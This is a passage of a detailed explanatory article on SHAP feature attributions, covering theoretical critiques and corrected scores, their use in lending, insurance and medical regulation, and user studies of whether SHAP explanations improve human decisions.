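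### What people want from an explanation

Kumar and colleagues then consider three reasons Selbst and Barocas give for wanting explanations: respect for the person, guidance on getting a different result, and a basis for debating whether the model's rules are justifiable.

Miller's review of social science research found that people explain an event by contrasting it with something that didn't happen. SHAP values contrast a prediction with the average prediction, but that average may be an outcome nobody could have. For example, a lender's model that outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal might have an average output of ¼, although every applicant is either approved or refused.

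People also select the contrasts that matter, whereas the Shapley value averages over all of them. In an example from Lipton, a beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. When a beetle has both, people prefer to explain its long wings by the temperature, because the wings would have stayed short without it, while removing either mutation alone would have changed nothing. Kumar and colleagues consider this preference fundamentally at odds with dividing the credit. The conflict is milder if we compare the beetle with one that has none of the three factors. The temperature's Shapley value is then ⅔ and each mutation's is ⅙, which ranks the temperature first, as people do, but still gives the mutations a third of the credit.

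Their example about guidance has one feature, x, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)². A person with x = 1 scores 2 and the average score is 0, so the feature's SHAP value is 2. A score of 2 is the maximum, so a higher x would lower it, but the person might conclude from the positive SHAP value that a higher x would raise it.

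Kumar and colleagues list questions that developers want answered when debating a model's rules, such as whether an error corrupted a feature, whether the model relies on a spurious correlation, and whether it is biased. SHAP values can prompt an investigation into any of these questions, but they don't answer them. The paper also cites early studies in which data scientists trusted SHAP output that they had misunderstood.

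### Facts that guarantee a prediction

A second group of critics starts from logic. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at the person's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if it stops being sufficient when we remove any member. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

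The refused applicant has two minimal sufficient sets, one containing only the job and the other only the payment record, so savings are irrelevant. Every relevant feature also belongs to some minimal set of features that could alter the prediction if changed. For this applicant, the only such set contains both the job and the payment record.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) showed that exact SHAP values can be zero for relevant features and nonzero for irrelevant ones. Later that year, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proved that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of variables. Both results concern exact values, so better estimators can't fix these problems.

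### The honours student

*Explainability is Not a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2024) illustrates the problem using a decision tree that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student takes up.

| Student | Humanities | Arts | Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours, any home | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Not honours, urban home | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Not honours, non-urban home | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The student has honours status, comes from an urban home and studies sciences. Honours status alone guarantees the prediction of 1, so home and field are irrelevant. But if all twelve combinations of features are equally common, the exact SHAP values are 0 for honours status, 1/12 for home and −½ for field.

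Working through the calculation for honours status shows where its zero comes from.

| Already known | Expected activities before | Expected activities after | Contribution | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 17/12 | 1 | −5/12 | ⅓ |
| home | 5/3 | 1 | −⅔ | ⅙ |
| field | ½ | 1 | +½ | ⅙ |
| home and field | ½ | 1 | +½ | ⅓ |

Honours status changes the expected number in every row, but its weighted contributions cancel, so its value is zero. The null-player axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes the expected number, but it doesn't guarantee the converse. Studying sciences gets −½ because it rules out the arts students who take up 4 or 7 activities. That is a reasonable answer to why the prediction is 1 instead of the average, 1.42.

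Marques-Silva and Huang also changed the tree's outputs of 4 and 7 to 2 and 3. The prediction for honours students stayed the same, but the SHAP values became 0.278, 0.028 and −0.222, which puts honours status first. They call the reason for the new ranking "inscrutable", but it follows from the contributions. The average includes the non-honours arts students, and when they take up fewer activities, honours status no longer lowers the expected number.

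### How common the disagreements are

An irrelevant feature can have an arbitrarily large SHAP value. In the conference talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) gives a two-feature model that outputs 1 whenever x1 is 1. If x1 is 0, it outputs 1 + 2α when x2 is 1 and 1 − 6α when x2 is 0. At the input (1,1), x1 alone guarantees the output, but its SHAP value is 0 and that of x2 is α, which can be any number.

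*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) responds to the possible objection that such models are artificial. It uses regression models that are Lipschitz-continuous, meaning there is a limit on how steeply the output can change.

The talk also includes a count over all 65,536 yes/no functions of four yes/no features. The last column of the table is the number of cases divided by the 1,048,576 predictions these functions make.

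| Disagreement | Functions with at least one case | Cases per 100 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value | 99.7% | 75 |
| an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10 |
| a relevant feature has a value of zero | 11.9% | 4 |
| an irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.9% | 0.2 |

The most common disagreement is often harmless. Suppose an applicant has a clean record and savings but no job. The lack of a job guarantees a refusal, so the clean record is irrelevant to that decision. With approval coded as 1 and refusal as 0, the lack of a job gets a Shapley value of −⅜ and the clean record gets +⅛. The positive value reflects a real advantage, because the lender approves half of all applicants with clean records but only a quarter of applicants overall. The advantage is also useful to know about, because this applicant could get the loan by finding a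 job, provided the record stays clean.

The rarer cases are more serious. A user who sees an irrelevant feature ranked first would probably misunderstand what decided the outcome.

### Corrected SHAP scores

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, keep the Shapley rule and replace the value function:

v(S) = 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

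This resembles a vote, in which a coalition either wins or loses, and the result is the Shapley–Shubik index of voting power from 1954. Adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so no contribution is negative and contributions can't cancel. Létoffé and colleagues proved that a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The honours student's scores are 1, 0 and 0, and the refused applicant's are ½ for the job, ½ for the payment record and 0 for savings.

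The applicant still can't work out what to do from the corrected scores. An applicant with all three features gets an approval that requires both the job and the clean record, and the corrected scores are again ½, ½ and 0. The scores are therefore the same for a refusal for which either fact was enough and an approval that needed both. Létoffé and colleagues proved a general version of this equality, in which the scores stay the same if v(S) is instead set to 1 when changing the features in S could alter the prediction. The applicant would learn more from the list of minimal sufficient sets than from the scores.

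For numerical predictions, the analyst must also decide how close two outputs have to be to count as the same. If only an output of exactly 30 counts, a sufficient set for the refused applicant must include savings and at least one of the other two features. The corrected scores are then ⅔ for savings and ⅙ for each of the others. If any output within 20 points of 30 counts, savings become irrelevant and the other two features get ½ each.

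These corrected scores can also be harder to compute. For the deterministic and decomposable circuits discussed earlier, ordinary SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time when the features are independent, but computing the corrected scores is NP-hard.

Létoffé and colleagues suggest a simpler alternative, in which the value function is the probability that the prediction stays the same. Existing SHAP software can estimate the resulting Shapley values with little extra work. For the honours student they are ½, 0 and 0. In tests on six small decision trees, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 4 to 15 inputs per tree, while the alternative never did. The alternative doesn't help with yes/no classifiers, though, because their outputs already take only two values.

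### nuSHAP

*The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) introduced nuSHAP, a program that estimates the corrected scores by permutation sampling. It usually can't check every possible input, so it tests whether a set of features is sufficient on a sample of rows. The set passes if every sampled row that matches the person on those features has the same prediction as the person.

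*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven data sets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and concentrates on the top five features. The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree that classified irises, 0.37 for a logistic regression on the Adult income data, and 0.0 for a neural network that classified handwritten digits. nuSHAP took 49 seconds per digit and SHAP took 281, but nuSHAP was slower on several small data sets.

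The paper concludes that there is essentially no correlation between the two programs' results, which doesn't fit the iris result. Marques-Silva goes further and says SHAP's results are of very poor quality. The comparison can't establish that, because the programs estimate the Shapley values of different games. It does show that people shouldn't use SHAP to find out which features guarantee a prediction.

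nuSHAP's results depend on its sample too. If no other row matches the person on any feature, each feature passes as sufficient on its own, and all of them get equal scores regardless of the model. Conditional Shapley values have the same problem when analysts estimate them from matching rows. Marques-Silva described nuSHAP as still a prototype in July 2026.

### Choosing the contrast

Another reply to the critics is to make the SHAP question more precise. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) argue that the person asking for an explanation should choose reference cases to fit a stated contrast. The analyst samples references from the chosen group, computes Shapley values against each one, and summarises the results.

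The refused applicant probably wants to know why the lender turned down this application and approved others. The natural references are then approved applicants.

| Comparison group | Job | Payment record | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all applicants | −5 | −5 | +10 | 0 |
| approved applicants | −20 | −20 | +10 | −30 |
| approved applicants with savings | −20 | −20 | 0 | −40 |

When this applicant is compared with approved applicants, the job and the payment record become the main reasons for the lower score. This answers the applicant better than the comparison with everybody, but it doesn't answer the question about change, since a job alone still adds nothing. Kumar and colleagues anticipated this problem. The effect of changing one feature alone is only one of the contributions that the Shapley value averages.

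Létoffé and colleagues object to fixed baselines because the calculation uses only the feature values of the two cases it compares. If a feature has a third possible value, the model's behaviour at that value can't affect the result. That matters if the explanation is supposed to describe everything the model could do, but a person who asks about a particular comparison doesn't need those other values.

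SHAP values depend on how common each kind of case is in the population, which analysts usually don't know exactly. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, by Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues, examines this problem. If the lender knows only that 40% to 80% of applicants have a steady job, the job's attribution for the refused applicant could be anywhere from −4 to −8. A stated contrast also helps here, because with one chosen reference case there is no population to estimate.

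### Additive models

For one class of models, SHAP values do show what would happen if a feature changed. A generalised additive model is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature:

f(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Under the interventional value function, the contribution of feature i is the same for every coalition, as in a linear model, so

φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ(Xᵢ)].

A feature's SHAP values therefore follow its curve, shifted to average zero. If one feature changes and the others stay the same, the prediction changes by exactly the difference between that feature's two SHAP values. Savings enter the loan formula this way, with a SHAP value of 10 for an applicant who has them and −10 for one who doesn't, so losing them lowers the prediction by 20 points. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, study the connection between Shapley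 values and generalized additive models.

This weakens Kumar and colleagues' example about guidance. A model with one feature is always additive, and their model's average output is zero, so the SHAP curve is the model itself. A dependence plot would show the peak at x = 1. The person's mistake is treating one point on the curve as if it gave the slope.

When features interact, the change in one feature's SHAP value may not match the change in the model's score. If the refused applicant gets a job, the attribution for employment rises by 10 points, but the score stays the same because the attribution for the payment record falls by 10 points. A user who relies on SHAP values to predict the effect of changing a feature first has to establish that the feature doesn't interact with others.

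### Which objections apply to what

An objection to the Shapley rule itself should still hold when the analyst chooses a different value function. If it doesn't, the problem was the value function, or the user's interpretation if the objection disappears once the user treats the Shapley values as answering only the question about the chosen average.

| Objection | Mainly applies to |
|---|---|
| One number per feature can't separate "either is enough" from "both are needed" | the Shapley rule |
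| Positive and negative contributions can cancel | the Shapley rule, in games that have both |
| The model runs on impossible inputs | the interventional value function |
| Redundant features change the other attributions | the conditional value function and the choice of players |
| Values depend on the population | the value function |
| Class labels count as numbers | the value function |
| A negative value means "change this feature" | the reading |
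| A value of zero means "no influence" | the reading |

Marques-Silva blames the value function for the faults that he and his co-authors found, and says that Shapley's theory is sound. He is right to blame it when the model's output is a class label. If a classifier numbers three species of flower 1, 2 and 3, the average label has no meaning, and renumbering the species would change the explanation. Explaining the probability of one species avoids both problems.

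It is only partly right about the honours student. The zero arose because the Shapley rule averages contributions, and here they had opposite signs. The corrected scores avoid this by using a game with no negative contributions, but they discard how far each feature moved the prediction. The refused and approved applicants have the same corrected scores, so the new value function hasn't removed the limit of one number per feature. General impossibility theorems show that other attribution rules face related limits.

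In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues call for reassessing the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP. The case for reassessment is strong where researchers used SHAP values to decide which facts guaranteed a prediction, what a person should change, or what causes an outcome. It is much weaker where they reported only how a model's predictions differed from a stated average.

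## Use in finance, insurance and medicine

Many financial firms use SHAP. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 118 UK firms in 2024 and found that three-quarters used AI. Of those, 64%, or about 57 firms, reported using SHAP, according to the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Only feature importance, a general ranking of a model's inputs, was more common, at 72%. The survey counted firms rather than models, so a firm that used SHAP once during development counts the same as one that runs it on every loan decision.

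### Why financial firms adopted it

The models these firms use help explain the figure. Gradient boosting, whose tree ensembles TreeSHAP can explain, made up 32% of all reported uses of AI. Transformer-based models came second with 10%, followed closely by random forests and decision trees. TreeSHAP is fast, and because it comes with XGBoost and LightGBM, a bank that already uses these libraries has little to set up.

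The format also suits lenders. A traditional credit scorecard awards points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up. SHAP similarly splits a boosted model's score into a starting value and one amount per feature, which add up to the score. Because a scorecard is an additive model, the interventional SHAP value of a feature in it is the applicant's points for that feature minus the average points for it. Staff can use SHAP values to fill in the same forms they used to fill in from a scorecard.

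The mix of models has since changed. In the 2026 survey by the Bank and the FCA, generative AI made up 56% of reported systems, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Foundation models made up 17% of uses in 2024, although the two surveys had different respondents and scope. Boosted trees have probably lost share, and one number per feature is a poor way to explain a chatbot's answer. But the growth of generative AI doesn't show that lenders have replaced their tabular models. The most common AI agents were for office productivity and coding, and no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as approving customer outcomes.

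Outside suppliers are a more immediate obstacle. They provided 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material in 2026, up from 35% two years earlier. TreeSHAP needs access to the trees, which a supplier may refuse to share, and KernelSHAP has to run the supplier's model many thousands of times.

### Turning SHAP values into reasons for refusal

A lender that refuses an application often has to give a short list of reasons, which the industry calls reason codes. It can derive them from SHAP values in four steps.

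1. Choose a background dataset and compute the applicant's SHAP values.
2. Add up the values of features that belong to the same reason, such as several measures of missed payments.
3. Drop any reason with a positive total, since it raised the score.
4. Rank the rest from the most negative and translate the top few into standard phrases, such as "insufficient savings".

Grouping related features can change the ranking. Three payment features with −4 points each rank below a single feature with −10, but as a group they total −12 and rank above it.

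The choice of background can matter more. In the loan-score example, the lender approves scores of at least 50. An applicant with no steady job, a missed payment and no savings is coded as (0,0,0) and scores 10. The exact SHAP values for this applicant depend on whom we compare them with.

| Comparison group | Job | Payment record | Savings | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all applicants | −5 | −5 | −10 | savings |
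| fully qualified applicant, (1,1,1) | −20 | −20 | −20 | three-way tie |
| applicant who just passes, (1,1,0) | −20 | −20 | 0 | job and payment record, tied |

Savings rank first in the comparison with all applicants because few people have both a job and a clean record. Having both is worth 40 points, but applicants average only 10 points from it, so this applicant is only 10 points behind. An applicant who built up savings in response to this explanation would score 30, and the lender would refuse again. Savings do not appear in the third comparison because an applicant who just passes has none either.

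Explaining a different output has a similar effect. Suppose the lender keeps all applicants as the background but explains the decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) instead of the score. The job and the payment record then get −⅛ each, and savings get zero. A lender could choose the background and output that produce the reasons it prefers, so it should fix both before it looks at individual cases.

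### Adverse-action notices in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to a statement of reasons, which lenders send in an adverse-action notice. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for the decision. It doesn't name SHAP or any other explanation algorithm.

The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways of choosing reasons from a credit-scoring system. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

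For an additive scorecard, both methods are equivalent to ranking features by their interventional SHAP values, but each uses a different background. They correspond to the first and third rows of the table, so a lender could follow the commentary and either name savings first or not name them at all. The loan score isn't purely additive, however, because the job and the payment record earn points jointly. The commentary doesn't explain how to divide joint points, and the Shapley value is only one way to do it.

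The commentary also limits the reasons to factors that the system scored. This favours interventional values for adverse-action notices, because conditional values can give a nonzero attribution to a feature that the model never uses.

Federal guidance on complex models has decreased. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued Circular 2022-03 on adverse-action notices for credit decisions based on complex algorithms, but its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The CFPB withdrew 67 documents that day but may still decide to keep some of them, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

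The withdrawal didn't change lenders' duties to applicants. As America's Credit Unions point out in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, these documents were not regulations and did not have the force of law. In another circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI may not rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons don't accurately identify why they refused an applicant. Regulation B itself requires specific reasons, which leads to the same conclusion whatever the circular's status.

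### The right to an explanation in the European Union

On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what companies must tell people about automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit standing as too low. According to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), the Court's main requirement is that the company describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how.

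Neither handing over the algorithm nor describing every step of the computation satisfies this requirement. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

The Court didn't prescribe a method of explanation, but it suggested telling people to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. For the applicant (0,0,0), a lender could explain that a steady job and a clean record together would have led to approval, while savings alone would not. SHAP values don't contain that information, but some of the scores used to compute them do. To compute exact SHAP values with the fully qualified applicant as the baseline, the lender has to score every combination of the two applicants' features, including a job and a clean record with no savings. The lender could report those scores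 directly.

Consumer credit is also subject to Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026 and covers credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data. Consumers can ask for human intervention, a clear explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The GDPR right is narrower in one respect, because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. However, the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender gives it a determining role.

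Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to high-risk systems when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The high-risk list includes systems that assess creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply generally from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. Like the other two provisions, Article 86 doesn't name an explanation method.

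### What supervisors accept

Insurance supervisors have come closest to endorsing SHAP. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, summarises guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. Under this guidance, supervisors could require tools such as Shapley values or LIME as a condition of using a complex AI system, provided that everyone recognises the tools' limits. Where the risks are high or the tools are inadequate, insurers could consider a simpler model instead.

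The guidance includes a sample message telling a policyholder that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. Such percentages are easy to read, but they leave out the direction of each effect and the comparison behind it. In the loan example, the applicant with savings but no job and a missed payment has values of +10 for savings and −5 for each of the other two factors. As shares of the total absolute value, these become 50%, 25% and 25%, which no longer show that savings raised the score. An insurer would do better to tell customers how much each factor added to or took off the premium, compared with a stated typical customer.

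Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn supervisors that explanations can be inaccurate, unstable or plausible but misleading, and that there is no accepted measure of whether they are correct. For SHAP, supervisors can check an estimate against exact Shapley values, but they have no accepted test of whether the chosen game fits the question.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that statements about what would have changed the decision may suit ordinary customers better than technical explanations. In their example, a lender tells a borrower that it would have approved the mortgage if the borrower's average debt had been 15% lower. The EU Court suggested something similar.

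Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think that regulators may have to accept some models that nobody can fully explain, if these perform better and firms manage the risks. The stakes are high when a model determines how much capital a bank must hold against losses, and Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning for this purpose. They suggest restricting the types of risk that such models cover or setting a minimum for the capital figures.

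US insurance regulators heard a sceptical introduction to SHAP in February 2026, at a book club run by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. In *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, Sheh (2026) gave personal views, not the regulators' position. Sheh classed SHAP as an after-the-fact rationalisation, meaning an explanation that fits the model's behaviour without claiming to reveal its process. This describes KernelSHAP well, but path-dependent TreeSHAP uses the model's internal structure, since its values depend on the order of the splits.

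Sheh illustrated the problem of impossible inputs with a model that uses age and height. To find how much being one year old contributed to a child's prediction, SHAP runs the model on one-year-olds who are six feet tall. It gives them more weight than one-year-olds of a realistic height because most people in the data are adults. The training data contains no six-foot one-year-olds, so the model's output for them may be close to random.

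Sheh suggested several alternatives, including models that people can interpret directly and versions of SHAP that use only real cases. In the slides, Sheh incorrectly told regulators that the Shapley formula gives larger coalitions more weight, an error they should not carry over into reviews. The formula gives every coalition size the same total weight. In Sheh's example, which divides the distance travelled by a three-person kayak among its paddlers, the empty boat and the boat with both other paddlers each have a weight of ⅓.

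SHAP output sometimes needs translating for an insurer. In one plot from a Swiss actuarial tutorial, a driver's age of 25 adds 0.279 to the model's output. If the model predicts the logarithm of claim frequency, as many insurance models do, this multiplies the expected frequency by e^0.279, or about 1.32. A reviewer would understand "32% more claims" far more easily than 0.279.

In August 2025, the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements launched Project Noor with two supervisors, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the FCA, to develop prototype tools for explaining AI models, as A&O Shearman reported in *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models* (2025).

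### A warning system for surgery

In medicine, the explanation often goes to a professional who can check it against the patient. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery*, built a system that warns anaesthetists when a patient's blood oxygen may soon fall too low. They trained it on minute-by-minute records from more than 50,000 operations. With each risk estimate, the system shows the features that raise or lower it, so the anaesthetist can look for one to correct.

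The attributions broadly agreed with the medical literature and anaesthetists' prior knowledge. In a test, anaesthetists also predicted low oxygen better with the system than without it. The results suggested that doctors who now anticipate 15% of such events could anticipate 30% with the system's help. But the anaesthetists saw the risk estimate and the explanation together, so the test doesn't show how much the explanation helped on its own.

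Agreement with medical knowledge is also a weak test of an explanation, because a plausible list of risk factors can still misdescribe the model. The swapped operating rooms in the earlier hospital study were a stronger test, because the researchers knew in advance what the SHAP plots should show.

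## Whether SHAP explanations improve human decisions

The anaesthetists in the previous section saw a risk estimate and its explanation together. To isolate what SHAP adds, researchers have to compare people who see only the model's prediction with people who also see the SHAP values. The answer depends on what they measure. Some researchers test whether SHAP values match how people would divide the credit themselves. Others measure whether people feel more confident or find the explanation clear, and a few check whether people make more correct decisions.

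### Agreement with intuition

In the earlier fever-and-cough test, the most common answer was an equal split, as in SHAP. In a 2019 follow-up, Lundberg and colleagues asked 33 crowd workers to explain twelve "sickness scores", three from each of four small models. The workers' consensus matched the Shapley values in all twelve cases but differed from the Saabas values in several.

These cases were easy because each score depended on one symptom, on two interchangeable symptoms or on none. Any rule that divides the credit equally among the symptoms that matter would also have matched.

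People's answers matched SHAP values less closely for a more realistic model. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked 20 students how facts about a pupil, such as absences, would affect the pupil's predicted mathematics result. For most of the pupils, the average rank correlation between the students' answers and the SHAP values was above 0.20. Weerts and colleagues call this strong agreement, but perfect agreement would be 1.

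### Checking alerts

Weerts and colleagues tested whether SHAP helps people judge if a model's positive prediction, or alert, is correct. In their first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged ten predictions that a person earned more than $50,000. They judged each prediction twice, first with only the model's confidence score and then with SHAP values as well. Their accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and a further test indicated that any real difference was smaller than five percentage points. However, some students may have kept their first answer after seeing the SHAP values.

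The second experiment avoided this problem by showing each of 57 participants, mostly graduate students, some cases with SHAP and others without. It also found no significant effect on accuracy, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect.

SHAP explanations did change what people thought about. For one pupil whose absences had a large SHAP value, 11 of the 29 participants who saw the explanation mentioned absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't see it.

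A reviewer can pay attention to the right features and still miss a wrong prediction, because SHAP explains the model's output, not the true outcome. In the loan-score example, the applicant who scores 70 has SHAP values of 15, 15 and 10 whether they later repay or default. To catch the error, the reviewer needs to notice an unreasonable attribution or have information that the model lacks.

### Professional fraud analysts

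In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested SHAP on a real fraud-review task. Three professional analysts reviewed transactions that an online retailer's model could not confidently classify as fraudulent or legitimate. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation of the score.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts and retailer. It used 500 transactions per condition instead of 200 or 300, and kept the real fraud rate of 15%, which the first study had raised to 50%. Analysts could also pass a case to a senior colleague. Some explanations listed randomly chosen features as a placebo.

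| Analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Time, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| data only | 62.0% | 60 s | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| data and score | 51.0% | 45 s | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 46 s | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| data, score and random features | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 s |

The revenue column gives the money lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. It is more informative than accuracy here, because an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time.

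The model's score lowered accuracy in the 2021 study and raised it in the 2022 study. In 2021, accuracy was 8.7 points higher with SHAP than with the score alone. That difference wasn't significant, but a rough 95% interval runs from about 0 to 18 points, so a useful effect remained possible. In 2022, with larger samples and a realistic fraud rate, the gain disappeared, and SHAP did no better than random features.

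The analysts were also 16 seconds slower with SHAP in 2022. Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes for every case passed to a senior colleague, which accounts for about 6 of those seconds. Practice may explain some of the rest, since the analysts saw SHAP before any other explanation and the random features near the end.

The analysts nevertheless rated the information they had as high quality more often with SHAP (64% of cases) than with the score alone (54%). They were sure of their decision in 27% of cases with SHAP and 24% without, not a significant difference. With LIME, they were sure in 36% of cases but were no more accurate.

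### Eight value functions compared

The largest of these experiments, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, April 2026), compared eight value functions with each other and with a control condition that gave no explanation. Its 37 participants completed 3,735 case reviews on five data sets covering maternal health, two kinds of consumer credit, income and card fraud. For each case, participants saw the model's score and could look up the feature values. Except in the control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short sentences based on them. They then decided whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

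The paper reports most results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If people feel highly confident in half of their reviews, the odds are 1. An odds ratio of 1.5 multiplies those odds by 1.5, which raises the chance from 50% to 60%. The same ratio would raise a 20% chance to 27%.

The table gives odds ratios with their standard errors. The ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

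| Value function | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-zero baseline | 1.04 ± 0.20 | 1.20 ± 0.15 | 0.57 ± 0.06 |
| average baseline | 1.05 ± 0.21 | 1.49 ± 0.19 | 1.17 ± 0.14 |
| uniform random values | 0.84 ± 0.16 | 1.02 ± 0.13 | 0.79 ± 0.09 |
| interventional | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 1.11 ± 0.14 | 1.18 ± 0.14 |
| interventional, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 ± 0.23 | 1.20 ± 0.16 | 1.52 ± 0.19 |
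| conditional | 0.99 ± 0.19 | 1.58 ± 0.20 | 1.23 ± 0.14 |
| counterfactual | 1.02 ± 0.20 | 1.55 ± 0.20 | 1.25 ± 0.16 |
| background filtered by model output | 0.79 ± 0.15 | 1.30 ± 0.16 | 0.68 ± 0.08 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates don't rule out moderate effects. If people were right in 80% of cases without an explanation, the 95% interval for their accuracy would be about 73% to 85% with the conditional version and 68% to 81% with the interventional version, so a large benefit from the interventional version is unlikely.

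The conditional, counterfactual and average-baseline versions clearly raised confidence. The abstract's claim that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence" is too broad, because the ordinary interventional version, which many SHAP users rely on, had a ratio of only 1.11, well within its margin of error.

The value functions may not account for all the differences between the versions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues computed all eight with trained explainers, which were not equally accurate. The explainer's top feature matched a careful KernelSHAP estimate in 80% of cases for the interventional version, but in only 63% for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual one. The last two, which were among the three versions that raised confidence, were therefore often wrong about the most important feature.

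The sample also limits how far the results generalize. Only 5 of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. Two-thirds had used Shapley explanations before, but on four of the five data sets, no more than 14% said they knew the subject the data covered. An experienced loan officer might be better at spotting an unreasonable attribution.

Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. Bias in favour of SHAP is not a serious worry, because a finding that explanations don't help does little to promote such software, and the researchers released their measurements. A bigger limitation is that Sérgio Jesus and Pedro Bizarro co-wrote all three fraud studies, so the studies are not independent replications.

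### Quality metrics and clarity

Researchers often compare explanation methods with automatic tests instead of users. Deletion and insertion tests remove the most important features first, or put them back first, and track the model's certainty. FastSHAP also used these tests. Other metrics reward explanations that concentrate on a few features or that barely change when the input changes slightly.

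None of the metrics that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues examined predicted higher clarity or confidence. The all-zero baseline did best on the deletion test and the filtered background did best on the insertion test, yet participants rated these two versions the least clear. The filtered version concentrated its attributions on the fewest features, and across all versions, more concentrated attributions were associated with lower confidence.

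This is a good reason not to substitute the metrics for user studies, but it doesn't make them useless. The deletion and insertion tests measure whether an explanation identifies features that matter to the model, and a correct explanation can still be confusing. People who find an explanation clear and feel confident may also still make poor decisions.

The experiment's design may also have put the filtered version at a disadvantage. This version compares a case with others that received particular model outputs, such as a refused applicant with approved ones. The comparison is useful, but only if readers know what is being compared, and participants didn't know which version they were seeing.

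Presentation also affects these ratings. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a method that hides one feature at a time. Participants, who were members of the public and medical students, reported better understanding and more trust with the simpler method, but mainly because they preferred text to charts.

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested six kinds of explanation, including two SHAP plots, on loan recommendations from biased models. Participants with better comprehension tended to have lower trust, which is the appropriate response to a biased model.

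### Clinicians and over-reliance

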